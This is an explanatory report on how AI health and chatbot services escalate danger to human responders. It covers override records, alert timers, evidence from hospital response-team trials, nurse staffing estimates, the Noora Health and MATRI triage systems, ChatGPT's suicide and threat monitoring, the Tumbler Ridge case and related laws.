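The software that reads the probe's score should send the alert whatever the model answers, and the answering model should not be able to delete, delay or downgrade it. The model may add cases through its escalation tool. A separate second check may clear cases with middling scores if the clinic has tested it as part of the trigger. Reviewers should read the patient's message before the model's answer, so that a reassuring answer does not shape their first impression.

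**Only a person can override an alert, and the record must show who and why.** Suppose a man with long-standing migraine often sends messages that score about 0.88, which puts him at level 2. After speaking to him several times, a nurse may reasonably stop the calls for his usual headaches. The software should require an entry like this:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Person responsible | The nurse, by name |
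| Reason | Known migraine; today's symptoms match his usual pattern |
| What the override covers | Level 2 alerts about headache only |
| Expiry | 14 days |
| What ends it early | A score of 0.98, a match with a fixed rule or a request for help |
| Review | A physician reads the entry within a week |

The narrow scope matters because people with migraine can also have a brain haemorrhage. A message about a sudden headache unlike any before should match a fixed rule and reach a clinician despite the override. The clinic should allow no standing overrides for level 3 alerts, but a clinician can close each case after confirming that the patient is safe.

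**Unanswered alerts escalate.** At level 2, the clinic has promised that a nurse will contact the patient within an hour. If nobody has taken the case after 15 minutes, the software can send it to a second nurse, and after 30 minutes to the clinician on call. The timer should stop only when staff reach the patient or record an override, not when someone opens the alert.

The clinic needs enough staff at the upper level to handle the cases escalated to it. A one-hour limit would have escalated 47% of the TREWS alerts, or nearly 15,000 of 31,591, and a three-hour limit would have escalated 27%. If a similar share of the clinic's alerts goes unanswered, the timer will only move the backlog to the clinicians.

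**Patients and staff can call for help without a high score.** The chat window should always show a button for requesting a person, and pressing it should create an alert without the model's approval. A nurse can first separate emergencies from questions about appointments or prescriptions, as in the hospitals that screened family calls. Relatives should have a phone number to call, because a confused or very ill patient may be unable to type. A later message such as "never mind, I'm fine" should not automatically cancel an alert. The patient can decline help, but a nurse should hear this from the patient directly and check that they understand the danger.

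**The clinic reviews overrides as a group** because individual decisions can look reasonable while the overall pattern is unsafe. In the earlier example, contact from a nurse was worthwhile once the probability of danger reached 3%. Suppose nurses override 60 level 2 alerts in a month without contacting the patients, and follow-up finds that 1 of the 60 was an emergency (1.7%). Under the example's assumptions, the overrides were reasonable on average, and the clinic should consider raising the threshold or rewriting the rule that triggered the alerts. If 4 were emergencies (6.7%), nurses should have contacted all 60 patients. Counts this small are uncertain, so the clinic should combine several months of data before changing a threshold, but it should examine every missed emergency straight away.

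## Providing responders who can help

An alert that reaches a named person on time helps patients only if that person can do something useful. Most evidence on this comes from hospital response teams, and it is less favourable than their wide adoption suggests.

### The MERIT trial

MERIT, the first randomised trial of medical emergency teams, took place in 23 Australian hospitals. Each had an emergency department and an intensive care unit but no medical emergency team. After two months of baseline measurement, researchers randomly assigned 12 hospitals to introduce a team and 11 to continue with their usual cardiac arrest team. For four months, staff in the 12 hospitals learned when and how to call the new team from lectures, videos, posters and lists of criteria attached to their ID badges. The researchers then counted events for six months.

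The main outcome combined cardiac arrests, unplanned admissions to intensive care and unexpected deaths. Arrests and deaths did not count if the patient already had a do-not-resuscitate order.

| Per 1,000 admissions | Usual care | Emergency team |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to an emergency team | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| Combined outcome | 5.86 | 5.31 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 |
| Unplanned intensive care admissions | 4.68 | 4.19 |
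| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 |

The increase in calls was far too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the other differences. *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) concluded that the teams did not substantially affect these outcomes. That wording is too strong, because after adjustment the plausible range for the combined outcome ran from 2.4 fewer events per 1,000 admissions to 1.9 more. The teams could have done anything from preventing about 40% of events to increasing them by a third.

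### Why MERIT may have missed a benefit

In *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams*, Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006) consider low statistical power the most likely explanation. The investigators had calculated that 18 hospitals would give a 90% chance of detecting a 30% reduction, but events were rarer and hospitals differed more than expected. In the baseline months, the combined outcome ranged from 0.58 per 1,000 admissions at one hospital to 19.83 at another. The investigators later estimated that they would have needed more than 100 hospitals.

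In MERIT, staff called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the calling criteria and later went to intensive care, which made any benefit harder to detect. If a team reaches 30% of the patients heading for a serious event and prevents the event in 30% of those, the total number of events falls by only 9%, which is close to the crude difference in MERIT. To achieve the 30% reduction that the trial was designed to detect, this team would have to prevent the event in every patient it reached.

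Four months may also have been too short to change how staff worked. The researchers reminded staff about the system only until the six-month measurement period began, then left each hospital to maintain awareness on its own. They also did not check how well hospitals had implemented the system.

The hospitals without teams also improved. Their staff may have read about emergency teams, and their cardiac arrest teams may already have been seeing some patients before an arrest. Either would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

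Chen, Flabouris and colleagues (2009), in *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams*, later looked for a benefit in the hospitals that most needed one. Among hospitals with a team, each extra event per 1,000 admissions at baseline was associated with an additional reduction of 0.59 during the trial. But a hospital that has two unusually bad months will tend to improve afterwards whatever it does. The hospitals without teams showed a similar pattern for cardiac arrests, so this analysis is only weak evidence that the teams caused the improvement.

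### Why the reviews disagree

Many hospitals have compared their results before and after introducing a team. Ranji, Auerbach and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Rapid Response Systems on Clinical Outcomes*, combined such studies and found 18% fewer deaths and 27% fewer cardiac arrests after the change. They then made the same before-and-after comparison for MERIT's control hospitals. Deaths had fallen by 27% and arrests by 37%, although these hospitals had introduced no team.

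The way hospitals count events can exaggerate a benefit further. Some studies counted every call to the cardiac arrest team as an arrest. Once a hospital has a second team for patients who have not yet arrested, staff call the arrest team less often, even if just as many patients arrest. Response teams also prompt discussions about whether resuscitation is appropriate, and some studies exclude the deaths of patients who then receive do-not-resuscitate orders.

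A trial in a middle-income country illustrates how a general improvement over time can be mistaken for the effect of a response service. Its wards introduced the service in stages, and the share of patients receiving resuscitation fell from 4.86% to 3.61%. After the researchers adjusted for the general trend and for differences between wards, the estimated effect disappeared (odds ratio 1.00, plausible range 0.69 to 1.48).

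The main reviews gave different weight to these weak studies, and some did not include the trials at all.

| Review | Evidence | Cardiac arrests | Deaths or survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, 2010 | 18 studies, nearly 1.3 million admissions | 34% fewer among adults outside intensive care | No clear change in adult hospital deaths |
| Resuscitation committee, 2024 | 3 randomised trials and 56 other studies of arrests | No significant reduction in any trial; improvement in 39 of the 56 | No significant improvement in survival in 8 studies |
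| AHRQ | 4 reviews and 19 newer US studies | Possibly a large reduction | Possibly a large reduction |

*Rapid Response Teams* (Chan et al., 2010) found that arrests fell without a clear fall in adult deaths, and that in many individual studies the number of deaths prevented was out of proportion to the number of arrests prevented. The way arrests are counted may explain part of this mismatch. If a patient moves to intensive care and has an arrest there, it isn't counted as a ward arrest, but if the patient dies, the hospital still records the death.

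In November 2024, the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation (ILCOR), which advises on resuscitation worldwide, published a draft review, *Medical Emergency Systems/ Rapid Response Teams for adult in-hospital patients* (Allan, Yeung and colleagues, 2024). The review rated the evidence as low or very low in certainty but still made a weak recommendation that hospitals consider a rapid response system to reduce cardiac arrests. The final version, *Education, Implementation, and Teams* (Greif, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), appeared in October 2025. According to the American Red Cross's *Knowledge Translation and Implementation*, it is based on the same three trials and keeps the weak recommendation.

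AHRQ's *Failure To Rescue* review is more optimistic, but it rates the strength of its evidence as low. It covered only studies published from 2018 to mid-2023 that included a US site. These criteria excluded MERIT, which was older and had no US site, and no other randomised trial qualified. A 2022 study of 56 US hospitals in *Circulation* was less encouraging. The American Organization for Nursing Leadership reports that mortality after the introduction of a team was lower than expected at only four of the hospitals and higher than expected at two.

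Some controlled studies found fewer deaths. *The impact of changes in intensive care organization on patient outcome* describes a trial by Priestley and colleagues in which a round-the-clock nursing service supported ward staff and hospital mortality fell. In Montpellier, only one of four hospitals introduced a team led by intensive care doctors. Unexpected deaths at that hospital fell from 21.9 to 17.4 per 1,000 admissions, while the other three saw no significant change, according to an abstract in *French Intensive Care Society, International congress* (2016). Comparing hospitals over the same period is better than a before-and-after study, but something else may have changed at the hospital that introduced the team.

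The evidence therefore supports having a responder available, but not any particular estimate of lives saved. It is also a poor guide to who should respond. The open questions listed by Allan and colleagues include the ideal make-up of the team, the best way to escalate and the cost-effectiveness of the whole arrangement.

### Whether more calls would have helped

One defence of response teams is that MERIT's hospitals called them too rarely. The hospitals made 8.7 calls per 1,000 admissions, a rate sometimes known as the "dose", but some researchers consider 15 the mark of a mature system.

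By contrast, a hospital in Melbourne spent 12 months preparing its staff for a medical emergency team. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* (Jones, Egi and colleagues, 2007) compared 1,116 patients who had operations before the team began with 1,067 who had them afterwards. Survival at 1,500 days, or about four years, rose from 65.8% to 71.6%. Staff called the team 52 times for the second group, or 48.7 times per 1,000 patients, which is 5.6 times the MERIT rate.

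However, the two rates are not comparable, because the Melbourne figure covers only patients who stayed more than 48 hours after surgery, while MERIT's covers admissions of all kinds. Ranji and colleagues cite two earlier reports from the same Melbourne hospital, with rates of 4.2 and 5.6 calls per 1,000 admissions. By that measure, the hospital's dose was lower than MERIT's. Ranji and colleagues also point out that most of the studies with good results had only 4 or 5 calls per 1,000 admissions.

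The size of the Melbourne benefit is another reason for doubt. At the earlier death rate, about 364 of the 1,067 patients would have died within 1,500 days, but only 303 did. The team received 52 calls, so its visits cannot account for all 61 fewer deaths even if every visit saved a life. Jones and colleagues suggest that staff education and a change of culture contributed. The second group also had less unscheduled surgery, and it had its operations in spring and summer, while the first group had them in winter. Survival was still better after the study adjusted for the type of surgery and several other differences, but it could not adjust for everything.

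*The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events*, a further analysis, compared hospitals within MERIT by how early they called. It found that each 10% increase in the proportion of early calls was associated with 2.0 fewer unexpected cardiac arrests and 0.94 fewer unexpected deaths per 10,000 admissions. It found no such relationship for unplanned intensive care admissions or for the combined outcome. The direction of cause is also uncertain. If a call to someone already in cardiac arrest counts as late, a hospital with fewer arrests will automatically have a higher proportion of early calls.

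For an AI service, the number of alerts is an even worse measure of dose, because software can produce thousands of them without anyone responding. The clinic should count the patients whom a responder reached in time to help.

### When nobody comes

Calls achieve little when responders are overstretched, as happened at a teaching hospital in Lagos, Nigeria. Ariyo, Lee and colleagues introduced a rapid response team on two units there in 2019, as they report in *Development, implementation, and evaluation of a rapid response system* (2025). They installed phones that called the responders at the push of one button, restocked the emergency trolleys, and trained the ward nurses and the responders. Over seven months, the units had 577 patients and made 95 calls, or 165 calls per 1,000 admissions, which is 19 times the rate in MERIT.

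Nobody came to 11 of the 95 calls, and the four team members never all arrived together. The average wait for the first responder was 13 minutes. Responders who missed a call said they had been busy with other clinical work. Doctors training in internal medicine, who were meant to be on every team, attended only 14% of calls. Many saw the programme as a research project with little benefit to them.

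The hospital also had no free intensive care bed for any of these patients. All six were occupied, and staff managed six patients in makeshift intensive care beds on the units. Of the 55 patients who had a call, 42 survived the first emergency, but 35 of those later died in hospital.

Overall mortality was 17.9% on the units with the team and 16.4% on two comparison units. The study was too small to interpret that difference, and the units were not randomly assigned. The team gave patients intravenous fluids at 42% of calls and drugs to raise blood pressure at 42%. Ariyo and colleagues judged the programme feasible and well received, and their account of its failures is useful to anyone planning a response service.

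A clinic using an AI triage service could repeat most of these failures. Its on-call nurse may be vaccinating patients when an alert arrives. Even if the nurse does phone the pregnant woman, the clinic may have no appointment that day and the woman may have no transport to hospital. The clinic's drills with invented emergencies should therefore continue through to an examination, because a drill that ended with a successful phone call would not reveal a shortage of appointments or transport.

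### Choosing who or what responds

The responder should be able to supply what the patient lacks. If the only problem is a bad answer, a stronger model may be enough. The pregnant woman needs a blood pressure reading and probably treatment, so her case has to reach someone who can arrange both.

| Responder | What it can do | What it needs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | Check the case within seconds and replace the answer | The full conversation and any relevant records | It cannot examine anyone and may make the same mistake |
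| Automatic pause | Hold back an answer or action until someone has checked it | Control over the model's output and a person who can lift the pause | The patient gets no help while waiting |
| Nurse or doctor | Question the patient, correct the advice and arrange care | Contact details, medical history and access to urgent appointments | Each can handle only a few cases an hour |
| Emergency service | Examine, treat and transport the patient | A location, a phone number and a short account of the danger | An unnecessary call can delay help for someone else |

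A pause works best when the danger is something the model is about to do. If a model with access to the clinic's records is about to cancel an insulin prescription, pausing it keeps the patient safe while a pharmacist checks. A pause alone would not help the pregnant woman, so a pause in a conversation about symptoms should come with a fixed safety message and an alert to a person.

Responders also need the authority to act, because having to find a doctor before sending an ambulance adds another step for a nurse. In MERIT, each team had to include at least one doctor and one nurse from the emergency department or intensive care, so the people who arrived could start treatment. *Recognising and responding to acute illness in patients in hospital* argues that experienced senior staff should have a "non-negotiable obligation" to attend. For the clinic, this means writing down what the nurse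 may do alone, such as booking an urgent appointment or calling 911 for the patient, and naming the doctor who must answer when the nurse needs advice.

The alert itself should contain enough for the nurse to act without searching several systems. In the pregnant woman's case, it would show:

- her exact message and the time she sent it
- her stage of pregnancy, her phone number and her location if she has given it
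- the reason for the alert, which is a score of 0.95 and a match with the fixed rule for late pregnancy
- the model's reply, placed below her message, and whether she has seen it

The last item matters because the model has already told her to wait for a routine appointment. A nurse who doesn't know this may not understand why she is reluctant to go to hospital. The nurse should tell her plainly that the earlier advice was wrong.

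### How many responders the clinic needs

Suppose the service handles 6,000 conversations a day and produces alerts at the rate of the earlier two-stage example, 781 for every 100,000 conversations. That makes 47 alerts a day, or about 2 an hour. If a nurse spends 20 minutes on each, the workload is

2 alerts an hour × ⅓ hour per alert = ⅔ of a nurse's time

One nurse on duty may not be enough, because alerts arrive at irregular intervals and some cases take much longer than others. The Erlang C formula, first developed for telephone exchanges, estimates how long cases wait when they arrive at random. The table assumes that cases take 20 minutes on average, that handling times vary widely and that nurses take cases in order of arrival.

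| Alerts an hour | Nurses on duty | Share of time busy | Average wait | Alerts waiting over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33% | 10 minutes | 20% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 40 minutes | 52% |
| 2 | 2 | 33% | 2.5 minutes | 6% |
| 4 | 2 | 67% | 16 minutes | 32% |
| 4 | 3 | 44% | 2 minutes | 5% |

The clinic needs two nurses. The software looks for a second nurse when an alert passes the 15-minute limit, and about half of the alerts would pass it if the clinic had only one.

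Keeping two nurses on duty around the clock takes 17,520 hours a year. If a full-time nurse works about 1,700 hours after leave and training, the clinic has to employ about 10. Handling the alerts takes only about 5,700 of those hours, the work of three or four nurses. A budget based only on the time spent on alerts would therefore fund about a third of the staff needed to respond promptly.

The nurses can spend the remaining time on work they can drop at once, such as answering routine messages or checking past overrides. Unlike the Lagos responders, they should not be responsible for patients they cannot leave. Kaiser Permanente's response nurses, who had no regular patients, are a better model.

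Small clinics can manage with fewer staff by sharing responders. A clinic with one alert an hour and one nurse has an average wait of 10 minutes. If two such clinics combine their alerts and nurses, the average wait falls to 2.5 minutes with no extra staff. The shared nurses would need access to both clinics' records and appointments. Otherwise, they would use up the time saved in the queue looking for someone who has access.

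These estimates depend heavily on the assumed 20 minutes per case. If cases took 30 minutes on average, two alerts an hour would fill a single nurse's shift and the backlog would keep growing. The clinic should time real cases during a trial period and plan for its busiest hours rather than the daily average. When alerts double to 4 an hour in the evening, about a third of patients wait more than 15 minutes with two nurses on duty.

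### What happens when the responders are full

However many nurses the clinic employs, all of them will sometimes be busy. The clinic should decide in advance how to handle alerts that arrive at those times, because otherwise they will wait in the queue.

Cases at level 3, which call for an immediate phone call, should go ahead of those at level 2. On a busy evening this could leave a level 2 patient waiting for hours, so the clinic has to keep its one-hour promise whatever else arrives. A third nurse could be on call at home, and software could alert that nurse as soon as more than two cases are waiting. If the on-call nurse is also busy, cases should go to an outside nurse line that has an agreement with the clinic. The clinic should confirm how many cases that line can take at night, when other clinics may also be using it.

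Patients need to know when nobody has read their messages. The fixed safety message should appear at once, however long the queue, and tell the pregnant woman to call 911 or go to a maternity unit without waiting for a nurse. A patient with a level 2 alert could receive an honest estimate of the wait and a list of changes that should prompt an emergency call.

If the outside line is also full, the clinic should stop accepting new conversations about symptoms and show emergency and out-of-hours phone numbers instead. The drawback is that some people will not phone anyone. But a chatbot that keeps inviting patients to describe their symptoms gives them reason to think someone will respond.

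If the clinic raises the threshold for the evening to shorten the queue, the software should keep recording every case that crosses the normal threshold and mark the ones that nobody handled in time. If unhandled cases recur at the same hours each week, the clinic needs more staff or fewer conversations at those hours.

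## Escalating danger in AI services used by the public

The non-profit Noora Health runs a service in India that resembles the invented clinic. It trains families in hospital to care for mothers and newborns, and after discharge they can ask questions over WhatsApp. Nurses and doctors receive more than 50,000 medical questions a month. Their most urgent task is to find the messages from people who need in-person care immediately, and software helps them do it.

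### Separating reading from deciding at Noora Health

Noora's first system gave a language model a list of danger signs and asked it to judge each message. Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*, describe its replacement, TRACE, which went into service in June 2026. TRACE works in four steps:

1. A language model translates the message into English. Patients write in seven languages, usually in Roman letters, and often mix two in one sentence.
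2. The model picks out symptoms from a fixed list of 184, guided by 745 examples of how patients describe them. It also notes context, such as the stage of pregnancy.
3. Ordinary software applies rules that clinicians wrote. Burning urination in pregnancy counts as an emergency only with a fever, and reduced movement of the baby counts only after the first three months.
4. A nurse sees whether the software has flagged the message, can overrule it, and refers the patient if necessary.

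The model only reports what the patient described, which is a narrower task than deciding whether the message is an emergency. Even if the model judges that the patient is safe, it cannot override a rule.

Jagga and colleagues compared several designs on 427 real messages kept out of development. Two clinicians had labelled each message. They agreed on 83% of labels across the full data set, and the senior clinician settled disagreements. The counts in the table were calculated from the published rates.

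| System | Emergencies caught, of 147 | Other messages flagged, of 280 | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of danger signs | 83 (56%) | 44 (16%) | 65% |
| Model with the clinicians' rules | 123 (84%) | 87 (31%) | 59% |
| TRACE | 119 (81%) | 73 (26%) | 62% |

Most of the improvement came from writing the rules down. A model that received the rules and made the decision itself did about as well as TRACE, and the difference could be due to chance. Separating the two jobs brought no measurable gain in accuracy and cost about 1.5 times as much per message, but it lets staff find the cause of a mistake.

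One pregnant woman, for example, reported a blood pressure of 167. The model correctly extracted severe hypertension, but the rule applied only to women enrolled as high-risk, so the software raised no alarm. Clinicians can fix that by widening the rule. Another woman asked about swelling on her unborn baby's lungs, but the model recorded that the mother had trouble breathing. Engineers have to correct that reading error. With the old system, staff had to look for the causes of such failures in the model's written reasoning, one message at a time.

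Clinicians have added 48 rules since June without changing the model's instructions. Jagga and colleagues see an advantage in not needing a costly re-evaluation for each new rule. A new rule can't make the model worse at reading messages, but an overly broad rule will still raise false alarms. One rule flagged a woman who was still bleeding a month after a caesarean, which the clinicians did not consider an emergency. Noora could test each new rule cheaply by storing the symptoms extracted from past messages and running the rule on them.

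The reading step remains a weak point, because TRACE can't act on a symptom that the model leaves out. A knowledge-action gap could reappear if the model's activations registered the danger but the model didn't list the symptom. A probe could catch some of these cases by flagging messages with a high danger score and no extracted symptoms. Noora would need a different model for that, since it uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose activations customers cannot see.

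### How Noora counted its mistakes

After launch, TRACE triaged 152,421 messages and flagged 28,535 of them (18.7%) as emergencies. Nurses marked 17.8% of the flagged messages, or about 5,100, as over-escalations. That implies 82% of flags were correct, compared with 62% in the test.

The test messages may have been harder than those in service. TRACE flagged 26% of the harmless test messages, a larger share than it flagged of all messages in service. The way nurses recorded errors may also have made the system look more accurate than it was. A flag counts as correct unless a nurse marks it as a false alarm, which a busy nurse may not do. Jagga and colleagues acknowledge that nurses under time pressure can make mistakes or depart from the protocol when they correct the software.

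Missed emergencies are harder to count. Noora learns of one when a nurse reads an unflagged message and marks it as an emergency. Jagga and colleagues give no number, but write that nurses did not report more misses than before. In the test, TRACE missed 28 emergencies and the old system missed 64, so reports should have fallen by more than half if the improvement carried over to the live service. Reports may have fallen that much, but the lack of an increase doesn't show that they did.

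Going by the deployment figures, TRACE left roughly 5,500 emergencies unflagged if the nurses' marks were right and it caught 81% of emergencies in service, as it did in the test. That would be about 4% of the 124,000 unflagged messages, so clinicians who labelled a random sample of 500 should find around 22 emergencies. If they found far fewer, Noora would have much better evidence that the system works.

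A missed flag does less harm at Noora than it would in a fully automated service, because staff still answer the patient and may recognise the danger themselves. No one knows whether faster triage improves patients' health. Noora plans a randomised trial of its whole WhatsApp service.

### Expert-written replies in MATRI

MATRI, another maternal-health assistant for India, answers patients directly, so its designers put a safety check in front of the answering model. The check sorts messages into emergencies, same-day problems and ordinary questions (Jha, Jain and colleagues, *MATRI*, 2026).

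The software first checks whether the message is about a pregnant woman, a new mother or a newborn. It then searches for phrases such as "heavy bleeding" or "seeing spots". If no phrase matches, a small model turns the message into a list of numbers and measures its similarity to 22 descriptions of emergency symptoms. The software classifies the message as an emergency if the similarity is above 0.50, and as a same-day problem if it is above 0.30. The larger language model answers only the remaining messages, and it can still escalate them.

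In an emergency, MATRI sends a reply that experts wrote in advance. In a medical emergency, users get an instruction to seek care immediately and a statement that the chatbot can't give emergency advice. Users who send suicidal messages get the number of a crisis line, and those who write about violence at home get a domestic-violence helpline. These replies contain no generated text, so they stay the same even if the model registers danger but would have written something reassuring.

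Everything then depends on the check, which can mishandle negation, as other phrase-matching rules can. Before accepting a match, the software looks for words such as "no" or "not" in the preceding 50 characters. As described, this would cancel the bleeding alarm in "I have no fever but heavy bleeding". The comparison of meanings could still flag the message, but designers should test sentences in which a patient denies one symptom and reports another.

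On 150 test cases across three languages, MATRI caught 88.5% of emergencies, and 90.9% of its alarms were correct. In an earlier round of testing, which had slightly lower overall results, it caught 43 of 45 immediate emergencies but only 35 of 45 same-day problems. Researchers generated these questions from expert-written profiles. Because 60% of the questions were emergencies, a smaller share of alarms would be correct in ordinary traffic.

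Real messages provided much less evidence. Of 781 questions from early users, only 17 triggered a fixed reply, 4 of them for emergencies, and experts agreed with all four. Jha and colleagues describe this as zero missed emergencies, but the experts here saw only those 17 messages, so they could not have found a miss among the other 764. One of the 17 was a vague description of pain that might have been a crisis, and the system had refused it as off-topic.

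A pilot on WhatsApp is comparing MATRI with a simpler chatbot by assigning users to one or the other at random. Over 14 days, MATRI's users sent 1.57 times as many substantive messages as the other group. Greater use gives the system more chances to detect danger, but message counts don't measure how many patients reached care. MATRI's emergency procedure ends with the message to the patient, whereas a Noora nurse can ask questions and follow up on the case.

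### Suicide risk in ChatGPT

General chatbots have far more users and usually know less about them. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reported that this came to about 1.2 million of 800 million weekly users. If reviewers spent five minutes on each person, they would need 100,000 hours a week, the work of 2,500 full-time staff. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the other users would add 8 million people.

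ChatGPT's usual response is therefore automatic. It shows local crisis lines, encourages the user to contact a professional or someone they trust, and in the most serious cases directs them to emergency help. Since May 2026 OpenAI has also offered adults a way to involve another person. The company's announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), and its help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, set out the procedure:

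1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. Automated monitoring picks up talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern.
3. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start that conversation.
4. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the case. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers are concerned too, the contact receives a short message asking them to check in. It mentions suicide as the reason but includes nothing from the chat.

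Monitoring starts this process, so the alert can go out even if the model answers inadequately. But the procedure covers only people who set it up beforehand, and the published steps end when the message is sent. They do not include checking that the contact has read it or trying a second person, both of which the clinic's timer would require. OpenAI warns users that the feature is not an emergency service and that a contact may not be able to respond right away.

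Parents who have linked their account to their teenager's may receive an alert when the monitoring and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress, but they can't read the conversations.

Risk can also build up gradually. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI has acknowledged its model's safety performance can degrade in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) later announced changes meant to help ChatGPT recognise danger that emerges over time. Describing a procedure does not establish that it works, and in the ChatGPT Health study the crisis messages did not correspond to the level of risk.

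### Threats to other people

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles threats to others. Classifiers, reasoning models, lists of blocked terms and other tools flag activity for trained reviewers, who read it in context and can dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. Investigators assess the risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. If they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies law enforcement.

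OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. The company did not disclose how many led to arrests, which countries received them or how the total compares with earlier quarters (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Without such figures, nobody outside OpenAI can work out what share of the referrals concerned a real danger.

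The company announced further steps at the end of October. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. Ending a chat stops the model from helping with a plan, but it doesn't send help to the person making the plan or to a possible victim.

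### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others (Ali, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*) in a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, a remote community in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers. They considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer the case to police. According to O'Leary, OpenAI shut down the account in June 2025 but did not refer the case because it found no "credible and imminent planning".

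The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed alerting Canadian police, but management decided against it. According to The Republic, the threshold for alerting police at the time was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack, as a police spokesman confirmed in a *Vancouver Sun* report reproduced in MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*.

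The warning came from the company's monitoring of accounts, not from a probe of a model's activations, so the case is not evidence of a knowledge-action gap inside a model. It belongs with the human failures described earlier, in which a warning reached people who could have called for help. But the Melbourne staff had a rule that required a call, while OpenAI maintains that its rule did not. If OpenAI is right, following the rule more closely would not have led to a call, and the fault lay in the rule's threshold.

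A threshold that requires signs of imminent planning works for someone who announces a target and a date, but it will miss someone who dwells on violence for months before acting. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose a risk without discussing the target, means and timing. The company would have referred the account under the new criteria.

The ban also stopped OpenAI from seeing further conversations on the attacker's first account, without making anyone safer. After the police released the attacker's name, the company discovered that this person had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for detecting banned users had missed. O'Leary promised better detection of repeat offenders, a direct contact with Canadian police and periodic reviews of the automated systems' thresholds.

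British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, asserting that a single call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). That is possible but hard to establish. Police would have had to find grounds to act in June 2025, and their action would have had to remain effective for eight months. Knowing the outcome also makes the old conversations look more alarming than they may have looked to a reviewer who saw many violent fantasies and few attacks.

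Outsiders can't settle the question without seeing the conversations. The province's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to give them to her government (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). The lawsuit may force OpenAI to disclose them. It also alleges that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it had promised (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

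### What the law requires

As enacted, laws in New York and California require operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which must include referring them to a crisis service. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's, SB 243, in January 2026. California also requires operators to report annually, from July 2027, how many referrals they have issued.

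An operator can meet the core requirement of either law by showing a phone number, and neither law requires it to alert a relative or the police. Both laws concern harm to the user, so neither would have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge account even if the attacker had lived in one of those states. They also target chatbots that maintain a personal relationship with the user, so they may not cover a clinic's triage assistant.

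Days after filing the lawsuit, British Columbia's attorney general said she had asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for artificial intelligence, according to iNFOnews.ca's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026). The request did not itself create a duty to report.

Lawmakers who require AI companies to report threats will have to decide how to treat both missed threats and needless reports. If a company faces penalties only for missed threats, its safest course is to report almost everything. Police would then have to find the serious cases among thousands of others, much as nurses do when a ward's alarm limits are too tight. Requiring companies to have trained staff review each serious alert within a set time and record their reasons would leave more room for judgement.

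Companies also give information to the authorities on request. OpenAI's policy on government requests allows disclosure without the usual legal process if the company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests received in the first half of 2026. In those cases the authorities already knew of a possible danger. They could not have asked about the Tumbler Ridge account unless another source had led them to it.

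### Privacy, false reports and harm from the police

Escalation means strangers may read conversations that people thought were private. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. The Trusted Contact procedure goes further by letting users choose the contact and warning them before any reviewer sees the chat. Users have no comparable say in police referrals, because a warning could prompt a dangerous person to hide or act sooner.

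Privacy rules can also make it harder to test a detector and learn which emergencies it misses. Noora's agreements with governments bar it from sending patient data to commercial labelling companies, so its test set is limited to what its own clinicians have time to label.

An alert can put the user in more danger. For example, a woman who writes to MATRI about a violent husband may share a phone with him, and he could see a reply listing domestic-violence helplines. It might be safer to ask whether she can talk freely before showing the numbers.

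False reports are a separate risk. Futurism suggested that someone could pose as another person and type threats into ChatGPT to get armed police sent to that person's home. Human review catches some crude attempts, but a reviewer who sees only text can't easily tell who wrote it. The company should therefore tell police how it identified the user and how certain it is.

Even a report about the right person can do harm. OpenAI told the *Globe and Mail* that unannounced police visits could distress a young person, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* by Edelson, a law firm critical of the company.

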